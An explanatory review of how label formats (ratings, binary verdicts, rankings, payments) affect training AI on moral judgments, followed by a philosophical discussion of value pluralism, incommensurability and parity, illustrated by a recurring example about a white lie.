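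Researchers can apply ordinal models to ratings they already have, without asking extra questions. But the models can't recover what Ruth meant by a 3. In their usual form, they let each person's cutoffs move up or down together but keep the spaces between them the same for everyone, so they handle Lena's harshness better than Omar's avoidance of the extremes. They also estimate the distance between two acts from the variation in people's answers, much as the Bradley–Terry model does with choices. If everyone gives both murder and stealing a bicycle the lowest rating, an ordinal model can't estimate how far apart the two acts are.

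## Do models trained on scalar ratings match people's moral judgments better?

Even an imperfect scale could give AI systems better training data than yes/no verdicts or pairwise choices. Researchers can test this by training copies of one model on different kinds of label and seeing which copy comes closest to people's judgments. Park and colleagues tried this in the first version of *MM-SCALE* (February 2026).

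### Training on whole lists

That version had 32,212 scenarios, each rated by three people. Several actions shared a picture. In one example, annotators rated confessing to a theft and returning the goods, letting a former thief back in, and feeling guilty about having stolen. The team averaged the ratings for each action and trained vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input, to rank the actions in the same order as the averages.

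This is listwise training, in which a model learns the order of a whole set of items at once. Its loss, the measure of error that training lowers, was ListMLE, which treats a ranking as a series of choices. We pick the best action from the full list, then the best of those that remain, and so on to the end. Number the actions from the highest mean rating to the lowest, and let s_i be the score that the model gives to action i. The chance of the correct ranking is then a product with one fraction for each choice:

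P(ranking) = ∏ exp(s_i) / (exp(s_i) + exp(s_{i+1}) + … + exp(s_n))

The loss is −log P, so it falls as the correct ranking becomes more probable. Suppose people rate changing the subject highest, then Dana's lie, then the blunt truth, and the model gives the three replies scores of 2, 1 and 0. Changing the subject ranks first with probability 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72 + 1) ≈ 0.67. The lie then ranks second with probability 2.72 / (2.72 + 1) ≈ 0.73, so the whole ranking has a probability of about 0.49. With only two actions, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model.

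Park and colleagues compared listwise training with pairwise training and with binary training, which counted an action as unacceptable if its mean rating was 2.5 or lower. Listwise training reached a Kendall's tau of 0.68, pairwise 0.60 and binary 0.55. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so if there were no ties, the models ordered about 84%, 80% and 78% of pairs correctly. Pairwise training did slightly better on the "unsafe rate", which concerns errors with unacceptable actions.

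### Order without distances

ListMLE uses the ratings only to put the actions in order. Three actions with means of 5, 3 and 1 give the model the same training signal as three with means of 2.3, 2 and 1.7, although people found every action in the second list unacceptable. Ratings were supposed to improve on comparisons mainly by adding distances and a zero point, but ListMLE uses neither. Annotators could have supplied the same training data by sorting the actions from best to worst. The gap between 0.68 and 0.60 is therefore evidence for training on lists instead of pairs, but it provides little evidence about whether people should give ratings.

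Ratings may still be an easy way to get the lists. Five actions require only five ratings, but comparing every pair takes ten comparisons, and someone who rates the actions one by one doesn't have to keep all five in mind.

One variant did use the numerical ratings, by combining ListMLE with a squared-error loss that penalizes a model for missing the mean rating. It had the best calibration, meaning that its predicted ratings were closest to people's. This is some evidence that the numbers helped, at least with predicting ratings. Park and colleagues left open whether models should be trained on ratings or rankings.

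The test also favored listwise training, because ListMLE trains a model to reproduce the order of the mean ratings, and the team tested every model on exactly that order. The annotators gave only ratings, so the team had to derive the pairwise and binary labels from them. If returning stolen goods and feeling guilty about the theft are both acceptable, binary training gives the model no information about which is better, so the number of pairs the binary model still ordered correctly is impressive. A different model might have done best on a test of which actions most people accept.

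The comparison tested whether models can learn the average order of actions, so these results don't bear on pluralism. The target was a mean, and the team had removed the actions that divided raters most. A model could have reached a perfect tau of 1 without representing any disagreement between people, or any conflict between honesty and kindness in one person's judgment.

### The revised version

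The revised version of *MM-SCALE* is a benchmark for existing models. It involves no training, so it does not repeat the comparison between formats. It has 21,977 actions and 8,444 pictures, and it keeps the actions on which raters strongly disagreed. Six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated the actions from 1 to 5 without examples, with three examples, or after writing out their reasoning.

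Every model scored between 0.93 and 0.96 on NDCG (normalized discounted cumulative gain), a common measure of ranking quality. NDCG adds up the ratings of the items in a list, giving less weight to items further down, and divides by the total for the perfect order. Short lists can score high even when they are badly ordered. For example, if three actions have mean ratings of 4, 3 and 2, the ratings are used without transformation, and the first three places have the usual weights of 1, 0.63 and 0.5, a random order scores 0.93 on average and the reverse of the correct order scores 0.85. Results near 0.94 may therefore show very little skill.

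Park and colleagues also ran a stricter test. They took pairs of actions that shared a picture and whose mean ratings differed by at least one point, and checked whether the model rated the better action higher, with half credit for a tie. The models scored between 0.53 and 0.62, where guessing would give 0.50. People scored 0.718 when the team held out one of the three raters and compared that rater's order with the average of the other two.

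Disagreement among the raters doesn't explain the models' low scores. Excluding the actions whose ratings had a standard deviation above 1 raised people's score to 0.799 but the best model's only to 0.664, which widened the gap between them.

The models also did poorly on two other measures. Their ratings were off by 1.16 to 1.63 points on average. If people's mean ratings were spread evenly from 1 to 5, answering 3 every time would be off by only 1 point on average. The models were bad at telling actions with mean ratings below 2.5 from the rest, scoring between 0.51 and 0.69 on a measure where guessing gives 0.50. So they often missed the rough verdict as well as finer differences in wrongness.

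Some of the models' difficulty comes from how they use the pictures and the rating scale, not from moral judgment. When people had relied on the picture, a checking model classified 54% to 79% of the models' explanations as based on the text alone or on nothing concrete. The five-point scale also reduced the models' accuracy somewhat. When Gemini wrote out its reasoning first, the share of actions that received one of its two most common ratings rose from 67% to 83%. More actions tied, and the extra reasoning didn't improve the ranking of the others. It is unclear whether the models would do better if they compared the actions directly.

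The human ratings weren't entirely independent of AI either. If a model's rating differed from an annotator's by at least a point, the interface prompted the annotator to confirm her answer. This happened for 24% of the actions, but annotators changed their rating in only 6.9% of those cases, so the direct effect was probably small.

### Toxicity and emotional awareness

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared label formats by training chatbots. The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five responses from an unfiltered chatbot to prompts about gender, scoring each response on toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, helpfulness and stereotypical bias, for a total of 27,375 ratings. The researchers then trained seven models on different versions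 of the toxicity ratings and measured how much less toxic the models' output became.

| Labels used for training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Five-point scale, every rating kept | −0.242 |
| Three-point scale, every rating kept | −0.225 |
| Agree or disagree, neutral ratings dropped | −0.198 |
| Five-point scale, average rating | −0.229 |
| Five-point scale, majority vote | −0.158 |
| Five-point scale, first rater only | −0.146 |
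| Five-point scale, unanimous ratings only | −0.039 |

Training on five-point ratings reduced toxicity 22% more than training on binary ones (p = 0.014), and keeping every rating reduced it 53% more than taking a majority vote. Ali and colleagues conclude that binary labels waste information and that disagreement carries "meaningful signal".

These results concern toxicity rather than moral wrongness, and they don't show which model matched people best. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the output, and a lower score counted as better. Suppose a third of people find a crude joke harmless. A chatbot that never tells the joke gets the best toxicity score but represents only the other two thirds. According to the extended version of the paper (2025), two human experts judged 50 responses to check the scoring, with 85% agreement.

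The comparison of scales has other problems. The team made the binary labels from the scale ratings instead of asking people for binary answers. They merged "strongly agree" with "agree" and "strongly disagree" with "disagree", and dropped the neutral answers, which left fewer binary labels to train on. The extended version of the paper acknowledges that such conversion may change what the answers mean, and recommends collecting each format directly. The scale also measured how strongly people agreed that a response was toxic, which mixes how toxic they found it with how sure they were.

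The team converted the five-point ratings into pairs of responses, so the models did not learn from the numbers directly. The study therefore compares finer and coarser ways of producing pairs. The training method, direct preference optimization (DPO), makes the preferred response in each pair more probable without a separate reward model. In a separate experiment on both toxicity and emotional awareness, DPO did much better than GRPO, a method in which a model writes several responses and learns from a numerical reward for each. DPO changed the toxicity score by −0.159 and GRPO by −0.020. The two methods differ in many ways, but this result is little evidence that models need to learn from the numbers themselves.

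The results on disagreement are harder to interpret than the 53% suggests. Raters differed in 85.3% of cases, so a dataset of unanimous ratings is very small, and its weak effect may reflect its size. Keeping every rating also gives about three labels per response instead of one. But averaging worked almost as well as keeping every rating, even though it leaves one label per response and erases the disagreement. This is probably because an average reflects strong minority views. If two people strongly disagree that a response is toxic and a third strongly agrees, the majority vote is 1 out of 5, while the average is 2.3. The study therefore supports avoiding majority votes, but it gives little evidence that models benefit from seeing the disagreement itself.

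The choice of raters also affected the models' toxicity scores, almost as much as the choice of scale did. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower than models trained on men's, and the difference between the five-point and binary scales was 0.044.

### Comparing and scoring in general

Shah and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, described a trade-off in which a comparison carries less information than a score, but people usually make it with less error. Which is better therefore depends on how noisy the scores are. If a person's rating of the same act can move by a point from one day to the next, their ratings will separate murder from a white lie but not one white lie from another.

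Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both ratings and rankings of chatbot responses and found that the two formats conflicted in about 60% of comparisons. Ties account for some of this, since people treated the two responses as equal in 40.8% of cases when they rated them and in 30.9% when they ranked them. But agreement of about 40% is still low. The formats would have agreed 33% of the time if people had answered at random with the same shares of ties and divided their other answers evenly between the two responses. When the ratings favored one response, the ranking agreed more often than not.

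A developer who switches from one format to the other may therefore train a noticeably different chatbot. Neither format is necessarily wrong. People who explained their answers often seemed to have cared about different things in the two tasks, so they may notice a feature more in one task than in the other.

Other early studies reached different conclusions. Ali and colleagues cite 2018 work by Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler in which reward models learned more easily from five-point ratings than from pairwise preferences, while raters agreed about equally well in both formats. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) added preferences to a dataset that already had ratings so that the two could complement each other in training reward models.

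*The Benefits of Diversity* (2026) also supports combining ratings and comparisons. It studied how to score many items on a limited budget when a comparison costs more than a rating. Ratings quickly gave a rough picture of all the items but separated the best ones poorly, and comparisons were worth the extra cost for those items. The same should hold at the bottom of a moral scale, where many very different crimes get a 1. A developer could collect ratings of everything and then ask people to compare only the acts with similar ratings.

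Comparisons have done better than scores in two 2026 studies in which language models gave the judgments. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), models judged several possible replies to each situation. Their comparisons matched the majority of human rankings 73% of the time, while their separate scores did so 63% to 69% of the time. Two different models also agreed more closely when they compared replies (a correlation of 0.71) than when they scored them (0.36). To reach a reliability of 0.8, a developer would need about seven scores per reply but 1.6 comparisons.

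The human judgments in that study were rankings, which may have favored comparisons, just as the ratings in *MM-SCALE* favored ListMLE. *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026) avoids this problem because its human data were ratings of emotional qualities such as arousal. A scale built from AI comparisons still agreed with those ratings 2.0 to 5.6 percentage points better than direct AI scores from 1 to 7 did. So asking a model for ratings is not always the best way to predict human ratings. However, language models may be worse than people at using scales, and neither study was about moral wrongness.

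### Asking how much better

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, make the strongest theoretical case for going beyond simple choices. They prove that no training method that learns only which response is better can always find the model a developer would prefer. In their proof, one model is better on the first of two questions, and another is better on the second. Two developers could agree about which answer to each question is better but disagree about which question matters more. Their choices between answers would be identical, so any such method would pick the same model for both, and one developer would get the model they don't prefer.

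In their example, one model fixes a dangerous medical error and the other makes small improvements to two other answers. The second model wins on two questions out of three, although the first is clearly more useful. Similarly, a moral adviser might give slightly better advice about white lies and much worse advice about violence, and still win most comparisons.

The proof supports cardinal labels, which are numbers whose differences have a definite size. It doesn't support ordinary 1–5 ratings, and Whitfill and Slocum explicitly reject these because the steps have no fixed meaning. They instead asked people how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one. Their reward model learns to make the difference between two scores equal the payment w:

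loss = Σ (r(better) − r(worse) − w)²

If someone would pay $5 to correct the medical error and $1 for each of the two small improvements, the correction outweighs both improvements together. Since some people name larger amounts for everything, the team divided each person's amounts by the standard deviation of that person's amounts. The payments were hypothetical, and people often name different amounts when they don't have to pay.

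Five labelers judged over 25,000 pairs of responses this way and reported that it took only about 6–10% longer than choosing. In one experiment, the two models compared differed on only three questions, so labelers could also say which model they preferred overall. Training on payments identified the preferred model 90.3% of the time, compared with 83.3% for training on choices. The two methods disagreed in only 48 of the 401 cases.

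Ordinary chatbot training gave more modest results. On new pairs, the model trained on payments favored the better response 51.6% of the time, compared with 51.1% for the model trained on choices. When pairs were weighted by payment, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. Training on payments thus helped with what people considered important, but the model did worse on questions of style (55.6% against 66.7%). Weighting the test by payment gives an advantage to the model trained on payments, although a similar gap appeared when another language model was used to judge which pairs were important.

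This is promising for measuring degrees of wrongness, because payments could separate stealing $110 from murder where unanimous choices cannot. But like choices, payments have no zero point. Whitfill and Slocum also treat the preferences as those of a single developer, and state that they are not trying to solve the problem of combining different people's preferences.

### What a fair test would hold constant

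A fair test would use one set of acts, including divisive ones, and randomly assign people to give yes/no verdicts, pairwise choices or scalar ratings. Collecting each format directly would avoid converting one kind of answer into another. The groups should spend the same total time rather than give the same number of answers. If a rating takes six seconds and a comparison takes nine, an hour yields 600 ratings or 400 comparisons. The instructions and examples should also match across groups, since the acts people have in mind affect how they use a scale.

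The models should begin as identical copies and get the same amount of training. They can't all use the same loss, because a loss suited to ratings doesn't work for choices, but researchers could try several losses for each format. They should also train one copy on the ratings themselves and another only on their order. Comparing these two copies would show what the numerical ratings add beyond their order, which the gap between listwise and pairwise training in *MM-SCALE* could not show.

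The test needs new acts and new people, some giving yes/no verdicts, some choosing between two acts, and some giving ratings. Each model would predict all three kinds of answer. Scores learned from choices have no zero point, so researchers would have to give every model a few answers in the other formats to convert its scores. If the model trained on ratings predicted new people's choices better than the model trained on choices did, that would be strong evidence for ratings. If each model was best only at predicting the kind of answer it was trained on, developers should collect the kind they want to predict.

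To test whether the models capture moral disagreement, researchers would compare the models' predictions with the full spread of people's answers, which requires answers from far more than three people per act. They would also need to hold out some people, as the revised *MM-SCALE* does, to see how well one person's answers predict another's.

Researchers could test how well each model captures value pluralism by changing the details of a case and checking whether the model's predictions move as much as people's judgments. Suppose Dana's friend will give the same speech again next week and has asked for honest criticism. Most people would probably judge Dana's lie more harshly, because honesty now matters more and the lie is less kind. A model that had learned only that white lies get a 4 would still predict a 4 for the new case.

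## Can one person's several values be put on one scale?

Suppose Dana's friend wants honest criticism before he repeats his speech, but he has also just lost his job, and criticism would hurt him badly. Honesty and kindness both matter a lot here, and they favor opposite answers. To rate Dana's reply, Ruth has to combine the two concerns into one number, and philosophers disagree about whether she always can.

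### Several values and one ranking

W. D. Ross gave the classic account of value pluralism in *The Right and the Good* (1930). He listed duties to keep our word, make amends, show gratitude, distribute goods fairly, help others, improve ourselves and avoid harming anyone, and he didn't claim that the list was complete. A stronger duty can override any of these prima facie duties. Ross thought that no general rule settles which duty takes priority, though the duty not to harm is usually stricter than the duty to help. Yet he held that the right act is the one with the greatest balance of prima facie rightness over wrongness, so he assumed that we can weigh duties that differ in kind.

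In his lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), Isaiah Berlin argued that values such as liberty and equality can conflict so deeply that any choice between them involves a real loss. He rejected the assumption that "all values can be graded on one scale", because we could then make moral decisions with a slide rule.

Berlin's claim goes beyond pluralism to incommensurability, a word philosophers use in two senses. In the weaker sense, two values are incommensurable if they have no common unit. This is no great problem for ratings. Suppose Omar always puts honesty first and considers kindness only when two acts are equally honest. He never converts one value into the other, but he can still rank a thousand acts, and a researcher could number them from 1 to 1,000. In the stronger sense, two options are incommensurable if neither is better and they are not equally good. If Ruth's judgments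 are like this, no rating scale can represent them.

### The small-improvement argument

The main argument for the stronger kind of incommensurability takes a hard choice and makes one option slightly better. Suppose Dana could tell her friend the truth, tell him the same truth a little more gently, or lie. Ruth reasons as follows:

1. The truth is not morally better than the lie, and the lie is not better than the truth.
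2. The gentler truth is better than the truth, because it is just as honest and slightly kinder.
3. The gentler truth is still not better than the lie.
4. If the truth and the lie were equally good, anything better than the truth would also be better than the lie.
5. So the truth and the lie are not equally good, although neither is better.

In *The possibility of parity* (2002), the philosopher Ruth Chang discusses the choice between careers in accounting and skydiving. Someone who can't decide between them will probably be just as stuck if the accounting firm offers another $100 a year. If the two careers were exactly tied, the extra money should settle the matter, as a free cookie would between two equally good sandwiches. Joseph Raz used this pattern, in which a small improvement to one option doesn't settle the choice, as a test of incommensurability in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986).

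Suppose we try to give Ruth's three options numbers, with a higher number for a better act. Ruth denies that either the truth or the lie is better than the other, so the two must get the same number, say 3. The gentler truth is better than the truth, so it needs more than 3. But then it also scores higher than the lie, and Ruth denies that the gentler truth is better than the lie.

A finer scale won't help, because this proof uses only the order of the numbers. If Ruth gives all three options a 3 on a five-point scale, the problem is hidden, but her ratings then leave out her judgment that the gentler truth is better than the truth.

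A researcher could instead count one act as better than another only if it scores, say, more than 0.5 points higher. The truth could then score 2.7, the lie 3 and the gentler truth 3.3, which fits everything Ruth believes. This stops working if the truth is improved slightly a second time and Ruth still can't decide between it and the lie. Each improvement must add more than 0.5 points to count as better, so the two together add more than 1, and the lie's score can't be within 0.5 of both the original truth and the twice-improved one.

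Another idea is to give each act a range, and to call one act better than another only if its whole range is higher. The lie could have a range of 1 to 5, the truth 2.9 to 3, and the gentler truth 3.1 to 3.2. But Chang argues in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice* that ranges can't represent such cases in general, and supports this with a mathematical proof. One difficulty arises with a kinder lie that is better than the original lie but not better than the truth. Its range must start above the top of the original lie's range. The original lie's range must reach at least the bottom of the gentler truth's, because the gentler truth isn't better than the original lie. Since the gentler truth's range is entirely above the truth's, the kinder lie's range is too. That makes the kinder lie better than the truth, which contradicts what we assumed.

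### Parity, vagueness and ignorance

Chang thinks Ruth's options are on a par. Parity is a fourth way for two things to compare, alongside better, worse and equally good. *Parity and Comparability* describes her case as having three parts: the usual three relations don't hold between some items, these items are still comparable, and vagueness in our words doesn't explain why the relations fail to hold.

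For the second part, Chang uses the chaining argument. Mozart was clearly more creative than a very bad painter, so the two are comparable. A series of painters, each slightly more creative than the one before, could lead from the bad painter to Michelangelo. Chang thinks that such a small improvement can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that "comparable with" is itself vague. Taking one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, but we can't conclude that a single grain is a heap. Elson argues that Chang's defense against this kind of objection covers only one of the two ways vagueness could undermine her argument.

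John Broome uses vagueness to explain the original hard choice. In *Is Incommensurability Vagueness?* (1997), he argues that it is indeterminate which option is better in such cases, just as it can be indeterminate whether a man with thinning hair is bald. His main premise is that if it is false that the lie is better than the truth, but unsettled whether the truth is better than the lie, then the truth has enough of an advantage to be better. If he is right, cases where it is unsettled which option is better can't border on cases where it is settled that neither is better. Critics have offered counterexamples to this premise.

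Chang accepts that the small-improvement argument alone is consistent with vagueness. She replies that hard choices, unlike vague cases, leave a question open after we settle them arbitrarily. If we decide by a coin toss to call the man bald, we have nothing left to find out about his hair. But if Ruth tosses a coin and calls the truth "better", she can still wonder how the truth really compares with the lie. Chang calls this leftover question "resolutional remainder". Someone who thinks hard choices are vague could answer that the high stakes only make Ruth feel as if a question remains.

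A simpler explanation is that Ruth doesn't know something, perhaps that the truth is better than the lie. Chang argues against this using matters of taste, where we are the authorities. Someone who has just tasted a coffee and a tea may be unable to rank them, even though she seems to know everything about how they taste. This argument is weaker in ethics, because few people would claim the same authority over what is right.

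These explanations have different consequences for ratings.

| Explanation | Why Ruth can't rank the truth and the lie | What it means for a rating |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | One is better, or they are equally good, but she doesn't know which | Each act could have a correct score, so she can give an estimate and say how sure she is |
| Vagueness | "Morally better" isn't precise enough to settle the question | Several sets of scores are acceptable, and any one of them is more precise than her judgment |
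| Parity | The two compare in a fourth way | No set of scores is correct, and she needs an "on a par" answer |
| Incomparability | The two don't compare at all | No set of scores is correct, and she needs a "can't compare" answer |

If Ruth merely doesn't know whether the gentler truth is better than the lie, she isn't denying that it is, so the proof against scales fails. A researcher can't tell from her answers alone which of the four explanations is correct, because under each she would prefer the gentler truth to the truth and decline to rank either against the lie.

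### How people trade values off

Most moral dilemmas in psychology force people to pick an extreme, which leaves finer trade-offs unobserved, as *Robots in the moral loop* notes. In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) offered options in between. They asked 1,745 American adults how a country that was certain to win a war should end it. Bombing civilians would make the enemy surrender sooner and save soldiers on both sides. In one scenario, 6 million soldiers would die without bombing, and each million civilians killed, up to 4 million, would save 1.5 million soldiers. Participants judged 21 such scenarios with different numbers, once for a war that neither civilians nor soldiers had wanted, and once for a war that the civilians had supported or the soldiers had volunteered for.

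Of the participants, 71% chose at least one compromise. The researchers then checked whether each person's answers were consistent, using the generalized axiom of revealed preference, a standard from economics. Someone violates it if her choices imply, directly or through a chain of several choices, both that one outcome is more right than another and that the other is at least as right. The 21 scenarios allow up to 152 violations. In the version where nobody had wanted the war, the median number of violations was 61 for random answers, 45 for simulated people who responded to the numbers as participants did on average, and 0 for the actual participants. Of those who compromised, 59% had no violations.

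Guzmán and colleagues conclude that the mind builds a "rightness function", which gives each option a real number, and then selects the option with the highest one. They fitted such a function to the average answers, where c is the number of civilians spared and s the number of soldiers saved:

v = α^(1/σ) · c^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) · s^((σ−1)/σ)

Here α is the weight of civilians' lives, and σ measures how strongly people respond when the rate of exchange between the two groups changes. The estimate of σ was about 2, which makes the function roughly √(αc) + √((1−α)s). When neither group had wanted the war, α was 0.61. In the example with 6 million soldiers, saving 2 million civilians and 3 million soldiers scores about 2.19, while saving every civilian scores 1.56 and saving every soldier 1.53. The compromise scores highest because the square roots make the first million lives saved in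 a group add more to the score than the fourth.

This is good evidence that people can weigh some conflicting values on what looks like a single scale. But participants had to choose an option and could not say that two were on a par. The options also differed by whole millions of lives, so none was only a small improvement on another. Someone who picked at random among many options on a par would probably have contradicted herself, so the results count against frequent random picking, but they don't rule out that people settled hard cases by habit.

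One such habit is to choose the middle option every time. This could produce consistent compromises, apart from the effects of rounding, because the midpoint always maximizes c × s, although Guzmán and colleagues say that no inflexible rule could do so. The habit can't explain all the answers, because participants on average saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them.

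The point matters for a dispute with the psychologist Joshua Greene, who had proposed that an alarm-like emotion rules out harming innocent people and can't be weighed against other values. Greene replied that his theory is compatible with people compromising. Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) answered in *Reply to Greene* that no version of it explains why people's compromises were so consistent. A habit of splitting the difference might explain some of that consistency without any weighing.

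Even if people use rightness functions, those functions may not carry over from one case to another. Guzmán and colleagues think people build a new one for each situation. The weight of civilians' lives rose to 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered and fell to 0.49 when the civilians had supported the war. A moral dataset puts lies, thefts and wars on the same scale, so consistency within one situation is not enough. Honesty and kindness are also harder to count in the same unit than civilians and soldiers are.

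### Refusing to trade

In the war study, 367 participants (21%) gave the same extreme answer in every scenario. No scenario saved more than seven soldiers for each civilian killed, so the model can describe a person who always spared the civilians by giving a soldier's life less than a seventh of the weight of a civilian's, or no weight at all. But that person may care a great deal about the soldiers and still think that bombing civilians is forbidden whatever it achieves.

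Psychologists call a value "sacred" when people refuse to trade it. *Omission and Compromise* defines a sacred value as one that people treat as having infinite or transcendental meaning, which rules out comparisons and exchanges. *The price of your soul* adds that people especially resist trading such values for money.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied both conflict between values and people's refusal to trade one value for another. In the 1980s, he found that people reasoned about political issues in more complex ways when two values they held about equally strongly were in conflict. Later, he and his colleagues told participants about a hospital administrator who had to decide whether to spend a large sum on saving a boy's life or on other hospital needs. Participants thought worse of the administrator if he took a long time to decide, even when he saved the boy. When he had to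 choose which of two children to save, they thought better of him for taking his time. Tetlock calls the first kind of choice a taboo trade-off, because it sets a sacred value against an ordinary one, and the second a tragic trade-off, because both values are sacred.

A tragic trade-off may be a hard choice like Ruth's, but a taboo trade-off usually isn't. Most participants presumably had no doubt that the boy's life mattered more than the money. They were offended that the administrator treated it as an open question. Such people can still rank the options, as Omar does when he puts honesty first. On a 1–5 scale, though, they may give a 1 to every act that violates the sacred value, however much good it does.

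Taboos also make it risky to ask people to price some things. Whitfill and Slocum asked labelers how much they would pay for a better chatbot response, which is a natural question when the responses differ in formatting. If the worse response encouraged someone to abandon a child, some labelers might refuse to answer or name an absurd sum. In a related example from Raz, many people would accept a well-paid job that takes them away from their spouse for a month but would be insulted if a stranger offered them the same money to spend a month apart. So refusing to name a price doesn't prove that a person never makes the trade.

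### A rating for each value

Ruth could also give each reply separate ratings for honesty and kindness. One reply is clearly better than another if it scores higher on one value and at least as high on the other. The ratings then match Ruth's view that the gentler truth is clearly better than the truth, but neither is clearly better than the lie.

Separate ratings for honesty and kindness leave too much undecided. With those alone, Ruth can't rank a trivial lie that spares someone great pain above the truth. She also needs some idea of how much each value matters. Suppose she thinks honesty deserves between 40% and 60% of the weight and kindness the rest. She then calls one reply better than another only if its weighted total is higher at every weight in that range.

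| Reply | Honesty | Kindness | Total with 40% on honesty | Total with 60% on honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 5 | 2 | 3.20 | 3.80 |
| Gentler truth | 5 | 2.2 | 3.32 | 3.88 |
| Lie | 1 | 5 | 3.40 | 2.60 |
| Much kinder truth | 5 | 4 | 4.40 | 4.60 |

The lie beats both the truth and the gentler truth when honesty gets 40% of the weight, and loses to both when honesty gets 60%. Ruth therefore can't rank the lie against either. The much kinder truth beats the lie across this range, so she can rank those two once the improvement is large enough. These sums describe Ruth's judgments without explaining them. Broome could say that the weights are vague, and someone who explains the case by ignorance could say that one weight is correct but unknown.

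Separate ratings can also show when someone is torn between strong concerns, which Flanigan and Si call conflict, or when people reach the same verdict for different reasons. But each rating still needs a fixed meaning. An annotator who dislikes Dana might also mark her down on every value, so the ratings might be less independent than they look.

Researchers must also decide which values to ask about. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* takes them from people's own explanations. It groups 3,783 expressions of value into 60 kinds and finds that language models rely on fewer of these kinds than people do. Giving the models profiles of the values people cited improved their match with human judgments by 64.3%. Rating every act on 60 scales would be impractical, so annotators would probably have to pick the relevant values first.

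### Finding values in text

Annotators could do less work if a model identified the values in a description. *Morality is Non-Binary* tests this with a sentence embedding, which turns each sentence into a list of 1,024 numbers so that similar sentences get similar lists. The paper uses 35,108 tweets that people had labeled for ten moral elements, such as care, harm, loyalty and betrayal. One version of the model trained on the tweets without the labels, while another learned to give tweets with the same labels more similar lists and tweets with different labels less similar ones.

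The researchers then had each model sort words from a moral dictionary into ten groups. For the model trained with labels, 71% of the words ended up in a group where their own element was the most common, compared with 45% for the model trained without labels and 56% for the original model, which had no training on the tweets. The original model's words separated most clearly into two groups, in line with earlier findings that such models distinguish things to do from things not to do. Models apparently learn something like a single moral scale from ordinary text and need human labels to separate the values.

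Even with labels, the groups overlapped heavily, and some of the similarities came from the tweets' topics. For example, care and purity appeared related partly because tweets about a hurricane often mentioned God. The embedding also shows only which values a text involves. It could detect both honesty and kindness in Dana's case, but not how much either matters to Ruth.

### Mixing ethical theories

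Aijaz, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Moral Judgment*, object to both scalar and binary judgments because neither comes with an explanation. They describe each case by three numbers that add up to 1, with α for consequentialism, β for virtue ethics (which focuses on character) and γ for deontology. They also divide these theories into 15 narrower ones and assign 30 cases to each narrower theory. Their system picked the right narrower theory 88.89% of the time, compared with about 7% for guessing. Without the three numbers and the measures derived from them, its accuracy was 85.56%. All the accuracies they report are whole multiples of 1/90, which suggests that they tested the system on 90 cases and that the difference is only three cases.

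A language model, DeepSeek V3, assigned the three numbers, so they don't measure how any person weighs anything. They give only each theory's share, not how wrong an act is, so a broken lunch date and a murder could both get 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. The spread of the probabilities also depends partly on settings. Aijaz and colleagues use entropy, which is higher when probabilities are more evenly spread, as a sign of moral ambiguity. When they sharpened the system's probabilities with a temperature of 0.6, which would turn a 60–40 split into about 66–34, the entropy fell from 1.66 to 0.61, even though the cases were no less ambiguous than before.

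A mixture of theories also differs from value pluralism. Ross's theory recognizes several duties but is only one of the 15. Conversely, someone could be torn between two theories that each recognize only one value.

*Accounting for Context* (2026) treats such a mixture as uncertainty. It gives each theory a credence, or degree of belief, and the credences add up to 1. To rank actions, one can multiply each theory's score for an action by the credence in that theory and add up the results. This puts everything back on one scale and assumes that the theories' scores are comparable. It can also produce what philosophers call fanaticism, where an unlikely theory determines the ranking because its scores are enormous. For example, suppose Ruth has 99% credence in a theory that gives an act +10 and 1% in a theory that gives it −10,000. The total is 9.9 − 100 = −90.1, so the act gets a very negative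 score although she is almost sure that it is good.

### Which values, and how strongly

Two judges can also differ because they respond to different values or because one responds more strongly to the same ones. Chun (2026), in *Moral Orientation and Calibration*, a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML, tries to separate these differences. It compares human ratings of hateful comments with scores from 40 language models. For each group that the comments target, Chun estimates how strongly six moral dimensions of the text predict people's ratings (a list of numbers R) and a model's scores (a list C). The measure of orientation is

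½ (1 + cos θ),

where θ is the angle between the two lists. It equals 1 when they have the same proportions. The measure of calibration error is

√( Σ (C_k − R_k)² / 6 ),

which is 0 only when the lists are identical.

Suppose there are only two dimensions, and people's numbers are 0.6 for care and 0.2 for purity. A model with 0.3 and 0.1 has a perfect orientation of 1, but its responses are half as strong as people's, so its calibration error is 0.22. A model with 0.2 and 0.6 has responses as strong as people's, but mostly to purity, so its orientation is 0.8 and its error is 0.4.

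The models' scores were closest to people's when both measures were good. Thirteen models did well on both in their typical results, but 12 of them responded to the wrong dimensions for at least one target group. Chun also found that the two measures were more closely linked among people than among models. Error fell by 1.32 for each unit of orientation among people, compared with 0.27 among models. Chun suggests that people learn which things matter and how strongly to react at the same time, while models learn them in separate stages of training.

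The formulas offer a less interesting explanation. The model with 0.2 and 0.6 had a large calibration error although its overall strength was exactly right, so the second measure partly repeats the first. Squaring the error gives

(|C|² + |R|² − 2|C||R| cos θ) / 6,

where |C| and |R| are the overall strengths of the two lists. The error therefore falls automatically as orientation improves, and the effect is larger when the strengths are larger. If the estimates for individual people were larger than those for models, perhaps because they came from fewer ratings, people would show a steeper slope even if they had learned nothing differently.

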